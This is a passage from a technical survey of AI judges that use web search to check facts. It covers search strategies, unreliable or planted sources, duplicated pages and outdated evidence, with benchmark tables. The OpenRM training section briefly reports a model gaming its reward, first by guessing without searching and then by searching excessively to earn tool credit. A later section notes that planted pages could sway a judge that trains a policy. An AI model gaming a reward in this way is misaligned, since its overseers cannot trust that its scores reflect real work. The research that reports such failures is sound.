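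Searching separately for each answer can also hide a conflict between sources, as in the *Chevron* question. The documents most similar to answer B probably explain *Chevron* as good law. They don't contradict the answer, so it earns the full reward. The search for answer A returns pages on *Loper Bright*, so that answer earns the full reward too. If the task is to choose between the two, the program should pool the documents from both searches and show the judge the same set for each answer. This makes the conflict visible, but the judge still has to resolve it.

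Whole-answer search works best for short answers on a single subject, and for training, where speed is important and an occasional miss matters less than in an audit. It can also be used as a first check to select answers for closer review.

### Letting the judge choose its searches

Most of the methods so far fix the searches before the judge has read any evidence. SAFE does adapt its queries to earlier results, but only within a single claim. A judge that controls its own searches can react to what it finds anywhere in the answer:

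1. The judge reads the question and the answer or answers, and notes what it needs to check.
2. It writes a query, or goes straight to a verdict if it thinks it knows enough.
3. A program runs the query and adds the results to the judge's context.
4. The judge reads them and either searches again or stops.
5. It gives its verdict.

In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of this kind, OpenRM, to choose the better of two long answers. The judge can search a copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers. For training data, they had a language model write a question about a document and then answer it twice, once with the document and once without. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one, which gave them more than 27,000 pairs without human labelling.

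Hu and colleagues started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and used reinforcement learning. For each pair, the model made five attempts, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the five. The reward was

R = R_verdict + 0.5 × R_tool if the verdict was right, and 0 if it was wrong

where R_verdict is 1 for the right choice and R_tool gives credit for using a suitable search tool. When they removed the second term, the model stopped searching and guessed, which they call "lazy searching". When they gave credit for tool use even after a wrong verdict, it searched far too often, because searching had become a way to earn reward without judging well.

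On test questions built in the same way as its training data, OpenRM picked the better answer 91.3% of the time. Much larger models did worse even when they could search, with Claude Opus 4.1 scoring 63.2% and GPT-4o 62.8%. The comparison favours OpenRM, which was trained on thousands of similar pairs and could have learned to recognise the style of an answer written from a document. RM-R1, a judge that does not search, scored 68.0% after training on the same pairs. This suggests that style does not fully explain OpenRM's score, although the two judges also differed in how they were trained.

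OpenRM's advantage almost disappeared on two established benchmarks it was not trained for. It averaged 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for RRM-7B, a judge that never searches, though RRM-7B took 420,000 examples to train.

Hu and colleagues illustrate OpenRM's strengths with an example that also shows how little a search may contribute. Two answers discuss foreign influences on Romanian culture. OpenRM searched for that general subject, found a passage on Slavic influences and preferred the answer with more specific detail. It did not look up one of those details, a soup supposedly known as "Sultan's soup", although claims like this need checking.

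Claims in the same answer often concern the same person or event, so programs that search for each claim separately keep finding the same pages. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed the judge in *EAVer* to reduce this repetition. It lists the claims in an answer, groups those about the same subject and rates its confidence in each claim. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it labels them without searching. Otherwise it searches for the group, writes a short memo on what it found and uses the memo for all the group's claims.

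Zheng and colleagues taught a small model this routine using demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.8. Claude received the correct labels in advance and wrote full worked examples, with real searches, that led to those labels. After automatic checks, 1,447 examples remained for training. The best version, based on Qwen3-8B, made about 80% fewer searches than VeriFastScore, the most efficient of the earlier programs.

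The table compares several of the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The first test set uses labels from VeriScore, and the second, FaStFact-Bench, uses human labels.

| Judge | Searches per answer | Macro-F1, VeriScore labels | Macro-F1, human labels | Unsupported claims passed, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
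| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 61.3 | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 63.4 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 63.4 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all ran on GPT-4.1 in this comparison. On the human-labelled set, each had a lower Macro-F1 than GPT-4.1 without search, so a search procedure can evidently make a hundred requests per answer and still leave the judge worse off. FActScore and VeriScore did let fewer unsupported claims through, so they presumably scored lower because they flagged more of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 without search scored 72.2, also above every earlier search program.

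On the set with VeriScore's labels, EAVer accepted 41.6% of the unsupported claims, slightly more than VeriFastScore's 38.3%. Its confidence is also unreliable for deciding when to search. It was right about 85% of the claims it rated as high confidence, 80% of those it rated low and only 67% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues explain that claims in the middle often sound familiar and lead to broad queries. For example, a judge checking whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 may find pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and misread the year. Claims with rare names lead to narrower queries and better evidence.

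The high-confidence group is riskier for the *Chevron* question. A model that learned law mostly from texts written before 2024 may have high confidence that courts must defer, and EAVer's routine would then let it confirm answer B without searching. OpenRM would search, but no query could find *Loper Bright* because its copy of Wikipedia dates from 2018, six years before the decision.

Results for other active judges are also uneven. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors, You et al. found that TIR-Judge scored 83.7%, while the other four active judges scored between 50.2% and 66.9%. Three reasoning models without tools scored between 70.4% and 73.9%. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, TIR-Judge only matched the models without tools, and the other active judges scored well below them. TIR-Judge's main tool runs code, so its success is weak evidence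 about search. The judges also use different underlying models, so the differences in their scores can't be attributed to their tools alone.

You and colleagues also note that an active judge can make mistakes at every step, from checking the wrong claim to misreading a good source, and that delays add up when each search depends on the one before. This method is most promising when an answer makes several related claims, or when reading one page is likely to lead to a question that can only be answered by reading another. It needs a judge trained for the job, since simply giving search tools to DeepSeek-V3.1 raised its score on Hu and colleagues' test questions only from 51.3% to 53.0%.

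### When a search finds nothing

All three methods often return pages that neither confirm nor refute a claim. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with their search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". In this sample, only about 6% of the unsupported claims (9 of 144) had evidence against them.

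A search may find no support for a true claim because the fact appears only in a book, a paid database or a court file, or on a page that the search did not return. Min and colleagues describe a biography that correctly stated that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. An annotator marked this as unsupported because Arbore's Wikipedia page does not mention it, although the newspaper's page does. Some claims can be verified only by combining several sources. When VeriScore checked whether people in Japan had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, no snippet mentioned both the tigers and the period.

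How much an empty search reveals depends on how likely it was to succeed if the claim was true. In terms of odds,

odds that the claim is false, after an empty search = odds before × P(nothing found | false) / P(nothing found | true)

If the search is equally likely to find nothing whether a claim is true or false, the fraction is 1 and the empty result is not evidence. Suppose that 10% of an answer's claims are false, and that the search finds no support for 95% of the false claims and 40% of the true ones. Finding no support then raises the odds that a claim is false from 1:9 to about 1:4, so roughly four out of five "unsupported" claims are still true. A judge that treats them all as errors will mostly penalize true claims, most often on obscure subjects, where the web has the least information.

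Finding no support for a claim is stronger evidence against it when the source ought to contain the fact. Min and colleagues checked a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her Wikipedia page did not mention the film, and the film's page did not mention her. Both pages could be expected to record the role, so its absence is a fair reason to doubt the claim. They also checked a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. His page did not mention any donations, but biographies often omit them, so the omission is very weak evidence against the claim.

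A search of OpenRM's 2018 copy of Wikipedia for "*Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*" would find nothing on the 2024 decision but a lot on courts' duty to defer to agencies under *Chevron*. A judge that counts missing support as an error would reject the correct answer and accept the outdated one. Before drawing a conclusion from an empty result, the judge should try a differently worded query and check that the collection is recent enough to contain the answer.

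## Screening out unreliable sources

A search can return ten pages that all address a claim, and some of them may be wrong. Most grounded judges have no separate defence against this. The usual starting point is to give the language model whatever the search engine returned and rely on it to assess which pages are reliable. Findeis and colleagues, for instance, state that their fact-checker relies on the model's own reading to assess web results.

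### Why a relevant page can be false

Search programs rank pages largely by how well they match the query. In one common method, a neural network turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, and the program ranks the passages by how similar their lists are to the query's. The score reflects subject and wording, so a page that gives the Leaning Tower of Pisa nine storeys matches a query about its storeys about as well as a page that correctly gives it eight.

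Commercial search engines use more signals, but these don't test the claim either. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai et al., 2026), a paper from the search company Baidu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes a ranking formula that combines relevance, authority, freshness and quality. Authority depends on the type of site, regardless of the question. Freshness depends on the publication date, and quality on how clearly the page presents its content. A tidy, recent page of false claims on an established site can score well on all four. The formula was adequate for people who could open several results and compare them. In one of the paper's examples, a user searches for the actor Donnie Yen's real height. A page whose writer feels that he is "not even 169 cm" tall matches the question closely but offers only an impression.

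A false page can reverse a judge's verdict, because the judge compares each answer with the evidence and a correct answer now contradicts it. If the only page on the tower wrongly gives nine storeys, a judge that follows its instructions will prefer the answer with nine, whereas a judge without retrieved evidence might have chosen the right number from what it learned in training.

### How models weigh conflicting sources

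Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early experiment on this problem in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected web paragraphs on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and it had to answer from those texts alone. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. For Llama 2 Chat, one of the five models, the data covered 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

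Paragraphs more similar to the question had a higher win rate in every model except GPT-4. Readability made no difference. Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either had no effect or lowered the win rate, but small edits that tied the text more closely to the question raised it substantially. The models tended to repeat the search engine's bias towards relevance. All five models are now old, and none was given a page's publisher, address or date.

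Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the publisher. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products, with each pair differing in one detail, and attributed the tables to invented sources. Thirteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had to choose between the two details. The researchers measured preference as the change in the probability of an answer when they added the sources:

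preference for source x over source y = P(x's version | sources shown) − P(x's version | no sources shown)

The models favoured government bodies, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 preferred both government bodies and newspapers to private persons and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The models applied this sensible-looking ordering to newspapers that did not exist. A name that sounded like a local paper was enough to make a claim more persuasive, and even a random username was more persuasive than the label "No source available".

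Official documents can mislead models far more severely. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws repeal, extend or correct one another. Models answered them without documents, with the true legal texts, and with texts altered to mislead. The alterations changed dates, scope or the relation between laws without stating a wrong answer outright. The prompt allowed the models to discount misleading material. Medical exam questions provided a comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models:

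| Model | Law: no text | Law: true text | Law: false text | Medicine: no text | Medicine: true text | Medicine: false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |

Most of these models did worse when the text was false than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Even a small share of false text greatly reduced accuracy. GPT-OSS 20B scored 88.4% on the legal questions with true texts and 53.9% with none, but only 35.7% when a fifth of the supplied text was false.

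Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models defer to false authority more in law than in medicine, and that larger models are more susceptible. Their results only partly support these conclusions. Four of the seven models scored lower with false medical text than with false legal text, and the smallest Qwen model scored slightly lower with false legal text than the next larger Qwen model.

In all three experiments, the models were answering questions. A judge instead evaluates a proposed answer, so these results are only indirect evidence of how it would behave.

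### Honest mistakes, copies and planted pages

Bad evidence often comes from well-meaning sources. A reporter may misread a study, or a page may be accurate but about a different person. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, describe a search for the occupation of Robert Jonckheere, an astronomer. The results also included a profile of Aimable Robert Jonckheere, a psychologist and statistician. A judge that read only that profile could mark "astronomer" wrong. Pages can also be outdated, and *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that such pages can cause a model to wrongly answer questions it gets right without retrieval.

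Copying makes an error harder to recognise. Language models can reword one article for hundreds of sites at very little cost, without reusing any of its sentences. Zhong and colleagues report a similar failure in their own system, although they do not say whether people or machines wrote the pages. A user asked what Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known Chinese adviser on university admissions, thought of Wuyi University. Many pages attributed similar opinions to him, but none led back to a verifiable statement by him. The system treated the similar pages as confirmation and kept the false claim.

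Some publishers plant false material. In 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated Russian disinformation about a third of the time, in some cases citing fake local newspapers as authorities. Schuster and colleagues cite NewsGuard's work as a real example of the weakness they measured. The chatbots were answering questions, but a judge that reads the open web is exposed to the same pages. If its scores are used to train a policy, whoever planted a page gains some influence over what the policy learns.

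### Keeping to a list of trusted sites

The simplest screen is a list of approved sites. FActScore, which checks biographies, in effect uses a list containing only Wikipedia. This approach keeps out most planted pages and takes almost no compute.

WebFilter, the system that Dai and colleagues built, is more flexible. It trains a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to restrict its own searches with the operators that search engines offer, such as a limit to one site or to pages after a certain date. Its instructions name sites to favour, including Wikipedia and Chinese government pages. During training, a larger model compares each final answer with the reference answer and assesses whether the operators helped. The reward is

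R = 0.4z + 0.2c + 0.4F

where z is 1 for a correct answer, c is 1 if the operators improved the search, and F measures the overlap in words with the reference answer. If all three are zero, the model still earns 0.1 for having used an operator. A badly formatted reply earns −1.

The share of queries with advanced operators rose from under 10% to over 75%, but accuracy improved much less. WebFilter scored between 0.4 and 1.5 points higher than DeepResearcher, a system with the same underlying model that can also open web pages, on six question sets graded by GPT-4o mini. The largest gain, on Bamboogle's 125 questions, amounts to about two more correct answers.

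A comparison of versions suggests which part of the reward mattered:

| Version of WebFilter | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two search rewards | 63.6 | 59.9 | 58.2 | 65.8 |
| With credit for using operators | 64.3 | 60.1 | 65.3 | 65.2 |
| With credit for useful operators as well | 63.1 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 74.3 |

The full reward helped most on questions that need several steps and did not help with the simpler ones in Natural Questions. Part of the gain may come from better queries in general, since the rule also rewards operators such as "AND" that do not restrict the source. Dai and colleagues measured answer accuracy on ordinary web searches without adding false pages, so the results do not show how well WebFilter would resist them. WebFilter answers questions, and nobody has yet trained a judge this way.

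One WebFilter example shows the drawback of limiting searches to a list of trusted sites. The question was what, according to an old commercial, cleaned a big carpet for less than half a crown. A search limited to Wikipedia found nothing useful. WebFilter then dropped the limit and found a post quoting the slogan of a product called 1001. A judge confined to the list would have had no support for the correct answer. A sensible compromise is to search the trusted sites first and widen the search only if they have nothing on the claim.

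### Scoring the source and its claims

A scoring system can admit a good page from an unlisted site. Zhong and colleagues built one for an AI search engine that writes answers from web pages. It handles the pages in three stages:

1. **Rank by contribution.** A language model ranks pages by whether they contain facts that help to answer the question, directly or as a step in the reasoning.
2. **Check trustworthiness.** The program tests the source, whether the content still applies, and the factual claims.
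3. **Organise what remains.** It removes repetition and arranges the useful passages for the model that writes the answer.

Each test in the second stage gives 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and the lowest result decides:

trust = min(source, time, claims)

A famous publisher therefore cannot make up for a false claim. Government and company sites pass the source test automatically, unless the question requires an official source. An individual writer passes only if their field, chosen from a list of 29, matches the question and a check of their credentials, past work, audience and behaviour finds no problems. In one example, a phone reviewer with more than 100 million followers qualifies as a source on whether to buy an iPhone 16 Pro, although the old formula gave individuals low authority.

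The claims test checks each claim on the page. It excludes the page if even one claim that bears on the answer is contradicted or unresolved.

Zhong and colleagues compared each new component with the one it replaced. For the last column, people compared two answers without knowing which system wrote each one. The figure is the share who preferred the new answer minus the share who preferred the old one.

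| Change | Pages rated useful and reliable | Answers that passed an automatic check | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source test that considers field and writer, in place of site type | +2.9 points | +5.2 points | +2.7% |
| Claims test, where there had been none | +2.4 points | +3.9 points | +4.2% |

The gains are consistent but hard to interpret, because the paper gives neither the starting scores nor the number of questions. The automatic evaluator also checks for reliable sources and correct facts, the same qualities the new components select for. The blind human comparison is better evidence of an improvement, though people may prefer an answer without being able to tell whether it is true.

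Passing companies automatically is a weakness for a judge, because a manufacturer's page is a reasonable source for the size of its phone but a poor one for whether the phone is better than a rival's. The claims test, by contrast, will drop many true pages on obscure subjects, since a search often fails to confirm a true statement. Audience size is a weak sign of accuracy in any field, and people can buy followers.

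### Why ten copies count as one source

The failure over Zhang Xuefeng suggests another screen, which is to require agreement between independent sources. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false before the search. Suppose also that a writer who looks into it separately will report it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Each separate report then multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so for k reports

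odds that the claim is true = 4ᵏ : 1

Writers who copy a report without checking it would have copied it whether it was true or false, so their pages don't change the odds that it is true.

| What the search finds | Separate reports | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 1 | 4 : 1 | 80% |
| One report on ten pages | 1 | 4 : 1 | 80% |
| Two separate reports | 2 | 16 : 1 | 94% |
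| Ten separate reports | 10 | about 1,000,000 : 1 | over 99.99% |

The difference is greatest when sources conflict. Suppose ten pages copy one report of a claim, and one equally reliable writer has independently found the claim false. The odds are then even, and the judge should leave the claim open. A judge that treated all eleven pages as independent would put the odds at 262,144 to 1 in favour of the claim.

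Language models tend to be swayed by repeated claims. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. Extra training reduced this effect by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources. These models were also answering questions rather than judging, and a developer who uses a commercial model as a judge usually can't retrain it this way.

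It is easier to group the copies before the judge sees them. Near-identical wording is the obvious sign of a copy. To find reworded copies, a program can look for the same quotations, the same unusual mistakes or a link to the same original. When Zhong and colleagues evaluate a set of search results, they similarly let only one page from a group of near-duplicates keep its score. Their claims test would need the same grouping before it counts agreement, and would also have to trace each group to someone in a position to know.

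A rule that demands two separate sources delays acceptance of new findings and rejects a true report that only one newspaper has obtained. It also makes little sense when the act in question takes effect through a single document. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Loper Bright* is enough to show that the court overruled *Chevron*, and law-firm notes based on that opinion add almost no further evidence.

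### Telling the judge who published a page

Developers can let the judge weigh the sources itself by putting the publisher's name beside each passage. This adds a few words per page and allows the judge to consider the publisher's expertise and vested interests. As with the invented newspapers, though, the judge may respond to how a name sounds.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested how such labels affect judges. The judges had to flag answers that cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. They were given the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards and, in some runs, a line from an official-looking record. For 24 faulty answers, the researchers deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

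| Judge | Faults caught from the texts alone | Faults caught with the wrong record line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When Shah and colleagues presented the same line as an unverified note from an automated tagger, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the faults they had stopped catching, although the change for Claude could be due to chance. Gemma again caught at most 5 of the 13 it had stopped catching. As models recovered these catches, they also raised more false alarms on correct answers. The study covers one narrow task, but it suggests that a label should describe how a source got its information and avoid words such as "official" or "verified" unless someone has checked the content.

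### When sources really disagree

Some pages that appear to conflict are about different things. Wan and colleagues found pages that disagreed about whether coral snakes live in Africa. One group of coral snakes does live there, and the pages that placed coral snakes in the southern United States were about another group. Two pages on sweeteners for diabetics reached different conclusions because one discussed erythritol and the other xylitol. A judge should check that pages address the same question before treating them as conflicting.

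Where experts do disagree, the judge can be given the best-supported page on each side and a third verdict for claims that remain in dispute. Choosing one side would hide the disagreement and might penalise an answer that describes it fairly. With the third verdict, an answer that presents either side as settled would lose credit. However, showing one page per side can create false balance by making a large body of research look equal to a single blog, so the judge's input should also include how much independent evidence supports each page.

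Models may also fail to use a third verdict when they are given one. When Schuster and colleagues offered their models the option "Can't be answered", most still chose one of two conflicting details in the majority of cases, even though nothing in the text showed which was right. Developers sometimes remove the distinction between conflicting and insufficient evidence. AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, labels 38 of its 500 test claims as having conflicting evidence and 35 as having too little. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, merged the two groups into "unverifiable" to test their fact-checking system.

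That system tries to avoid biased reporting by going to primary sources, as professional fact-checkers do. For a claim about what Donald Trump posted, it prefers his account to news stories about the post. The account is good evidence that he wrote the words but very weak evidence that they are true. Eldifrawi and colleagues also discuss his 2025 claim that the Biden administration had spent millions on making mice transgender. CNN and other outlets reported that the claim was false, while Eldifrawi and colleagues describe spending records on the White House website as supporting it. Trump's administration ran that website in 2025, so the page came from a party to the dispute. Spending records can show which experiments received money and how much, but a judge would need evidence from outside the White House to assess whether Trump described those experiments fairly.

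## Catching evidence that is out of date

A page that was accurate when written can still lead a judge to the wrong verdict if the facts have changed since. Checks on the source mostly miss this, because reputable publishers often leave old legal guides, medical guidelines and software manuals online after newer ones replace them. The judge, or the program that supplies its evidence, has to determine whether a page still applies, and the date at the top of the page is not enough to tell.

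### Three dates that are easy to confuse

Take a law school's guide from 2020 that explains the duty of federal courts to defer to agencies under *Chevron*:

| Date | For the 2020 guide |
|---|---|
| When the author wrote the page | 2020 |
| When its content stopped applying | June 2024, with *Loper Bright* |
| When the question is about | Today, unless the user gives another date |

If the content of a page applied from date s until date e, and the question is about date t, the page is usable evidence when

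s ≤ t < e

This condition does not include the date of writing. The date is still a useful clue, because an author can't report a change that hasn't happened yet. But a guide copied from an old textbook in 2025 is out of date the day it appears, while the 1984 opinion remains good evidence of what the Court decided that year.

Suppose a judge has to choose between the two answers on deference, and the search returns only the 2020 guide. Answer B, that courts must defer, agrees with the guide. Answer A, that they need not, contradicts it and relies on a decision the guide does not mention. A judge that follows the evidence will wrongly prefer B. A blind judge whose training included text from after June 2024 might well have chosen A. If the user had asked about the law in 2019, however, the guide would be the right evidence and a page from 2025 could mislead the judge.

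Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, studied both errors in questions about statutes. A model may apply a rule that an amendment has replaced, or it may prefer the newer version when an older one governs the facts of the case. They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Without retrieval, the models did much worse on law that had changed after their training ended. The researchers conclude that a legal AI system should treat the dates between which a provision applies as a hard constraint, rather than simply favour the newest version.

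Putting the date in the prompt may not be enough. The benchmark paper *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) had six models judge 1,913 Japanese claims from LLM answers, and only some of the models responded to a stated reference time.

### How one old document overturns a correct answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning*, from the University of Southern Denmark, measures how often an outdated document makes a model abandon a correct answer. The researchers collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, and verified each against dated official sources. The cases cover medicine (87), law (100), software (60) and the policies of online platforms (70). Each has a question, the current answer, the answer that used to be correct, and a short document supporting each answer.

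An answer counts as overturned only if the model gets the question right without a document and then fails to give the current answer after it sees the outdated one:

rate = answers overturned / answers correct without a document

Questions that the model gets wrong on its own drop out of the calculation, so the rate measures harm from retrieval alone.

In the neutral version of the test, the prompt included the old recommendation and its year but no advice on how to use it. On the medical questions, this prompt overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The instruction did not correct any wrong answers in either model.

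Grounded judges often work under a similar instruction. Eldifrawi and colleagues, for example, tell the model in their fact-checking prompt to judge only by the evidence and not to rely on prior knowledge. This is sensible when the evidence is current, but it also discourages the judge from using knowledge that could show that a page is out of date.

Larger models were no less likely to be misled by outdated documents. The table shows how often an outdated document overturned a correct answer when the prompt included the instruction to follow the document. The GPT-5.5 results appear to come from the same set-up.

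| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47 of 55 (85%) | 33 of 54 (61%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 of 64 (91%) | 26 of 75 (35%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 of 83 (89%) | 12 of 46 (26%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |

GPT-5.5 had correctly answered at least 92% of the questions in each field without help, so it evidently could give the current medical advice but switched away from it. The samples outside medicine are small.

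Leaving out the documents would not solve the problem, because models' own knowledge also goes out of date. Without retrieval, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 100% on questions about long-settled medical reversals to 76% on questions about recent ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 100% to 87%. The models followed whichever document they received. When given current documents and the same instruction in the prompt, six open models kept all their correct answers on the medical questions and corrected 97% to 100% of their wrong ones.

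Some models followed old advice that they could recognise as old. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain, it labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but also wrongly gave that label to 39 current ones. When a separate prompt asked for an answer, outdated documents still overturned 35 of the 53 answers in the comparison.

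### Why a date is not enough

*Stale-Document Poisoning* also isolated the effect of dates. For 50 of the reversals, official sources made clear when the old advice stopped applying. Each model saw the same old evidence twice, once with a question date when the advice was still valid and once with a later date. Each time, it chose between the old and the current answer. A correct switch meant choosing the old answer for the earlier date and the current one for the later date.

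| Model | Correct switches with dates only | With the end date in a sentence | With the end date in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The first column makes sense because a 2018 document and a question about 2026 don't show whether anything changed in between, so the model has to rely on its own knowledge. Once the prompt includes the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. Smaller models had trouble even with this. With the end date stated, the share of old answers from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B fell by only 18 to 42 percentage points between the earlier and the later question date.

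All these models were answering questions, so applying the results to judges is an inference. The inference seems fair for pairwise judging, where the judge also chooses between an old answer and a new one. But a judge sees the answers in full, and an answer that mentions *Loper Bright* might alert it to the change.

The study used GPT-4o to sort the models' answers into current, superseded and unclear, and gave it both the current and the superseded answer for comparison. GPT-4o agreed with the final human labels on 185 of 200 responses. A judge can apparently recognise an outdated answer when someone has already identified which version is current.

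### A direct test on judges

Shah and colleagues, who showed that an official-looking record can hide faults from a judge, designed their experiment to find out whether judges check dates at all. They used the numbered documents, known as RFCs, that set out technical standards for the internet. The publisher's index records which RFC replaced which, so the correct verdicts required no human labelling. For each of 48 replacements, the judge reviewed four answers:

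| The answer cites | Date of the question | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The old standard | After its replacement | Wrong |
| The new standard | After the replacement | Correct |
| The old standard | Before its replacement | Correct |
| Another old standard, which a newer one amended but did not replace | After the amendment | Correct |

These matched answers show when a judge is using a shortcut. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 answers that cited the old standard on a date when it was still in force, so it was mostly reacting to the document's age. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut these false alarms to five. The four judges in the main experiment rarely made this mistake.

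The researchers removed from the abstracts any sentence that stated the replacement, and they counted a catch only if the judge gave replacement as its reason. When given a correct record of replacements, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. This shows little about the judges, since a simple program that looks up the record would catch all 48.

Real records are often incomplete, and when the researchers deleted 24 replacements from this one, the judges missed most of the affected faults. The table shows how many of the 24 they caught with that record and with two other ways of presenting it:

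| Judge | No record | Record reads "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The judges made no comment on nearly all the faults they missed. Although the wording "no replacement recorded" was true, they still caught far fewer faults than they did without a record. A different random set of deletions, which shared 12 faults with the first, produced a similar drop for every judge.

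When warned that the record was incomplete, three judges again caught most of the out-of-date evidence they had stopped catching, although the change for Claude could be due to chance. The warning also brought back false alarms on standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced. Across 48 answers involving such standards, false alarms rose from zero to six for Gemini, zero to eight for GPT-5.5 and four to seven for Claude. The record was correct about all 48 standards, so the judges had no good reason to change their verdicts. They seem to have switched from trusting the record to largely ignoring it, instead of weighing it against the texts in each case.

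The silent passes may have occurred because the reply format gave judges no way to report a conflict. When Shah and colleagues added an option to do so, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, but GPT-5.5 used it for two, Gemma for three and Claude for none.

The judges also did better when the old and new documents had similar titles. Without a record, they caught 29 to 33 of the 33 faults in which the old and new standards had nearly identical titles. Of the other 15 faults, GPT-5.5 caught 13, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. The *Loper Bright* opinion and a guide to *Chevron* have quite different titles, so a judge may find them harder to connect than two editions of a standard.

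The most useful evidence may be the sentence in the newer document announcing that it replaces the older one. In the pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 caught all 24 outdated citations when they could see that notice, and they never wrongly flagged the same citations as replaced at earlier dates. A summary that omits the notice or its date therefore removes the evidence the judge needs most.

### Old labels in fact-checking data

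Datasets for testing judges also go out of date, so a judge with current evidence can be marked wrong for a correct verdict. Eldifrawi and colleagues looked for such cases by giving three open models recent evidence from Google's AI search. When all three models agreed on a verdict that differed from the dataset's label, the researchers compared the new evidence with the old. They found 57 date mismatches among the 500 test claims in AVeriTeC.

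Removing these 57 claims raised their system's accuracy from 78% to 88%. Accuracy would rise by almost exactly this much if the system had got all 57 wrong, because 390 correct verdicts are 78% of 500 claims and 88% of the remaining 443. The increase therefore comes from removing disputed claims and does not show that the system became better at checking facts.

Some of the newer verdicts also seem to contain a date error. One claim was that the US Surgeon General had "previously said" that masks were not effective in protecting the public from the coronavirus. AVeriTeC labels it true. The newer evidence described his early statements discouraging the public from buying and wearing masks, then noted that officials later reversed the guidance. All three models marked the claim false, even though the reversal doesn't change what he had said earlier.

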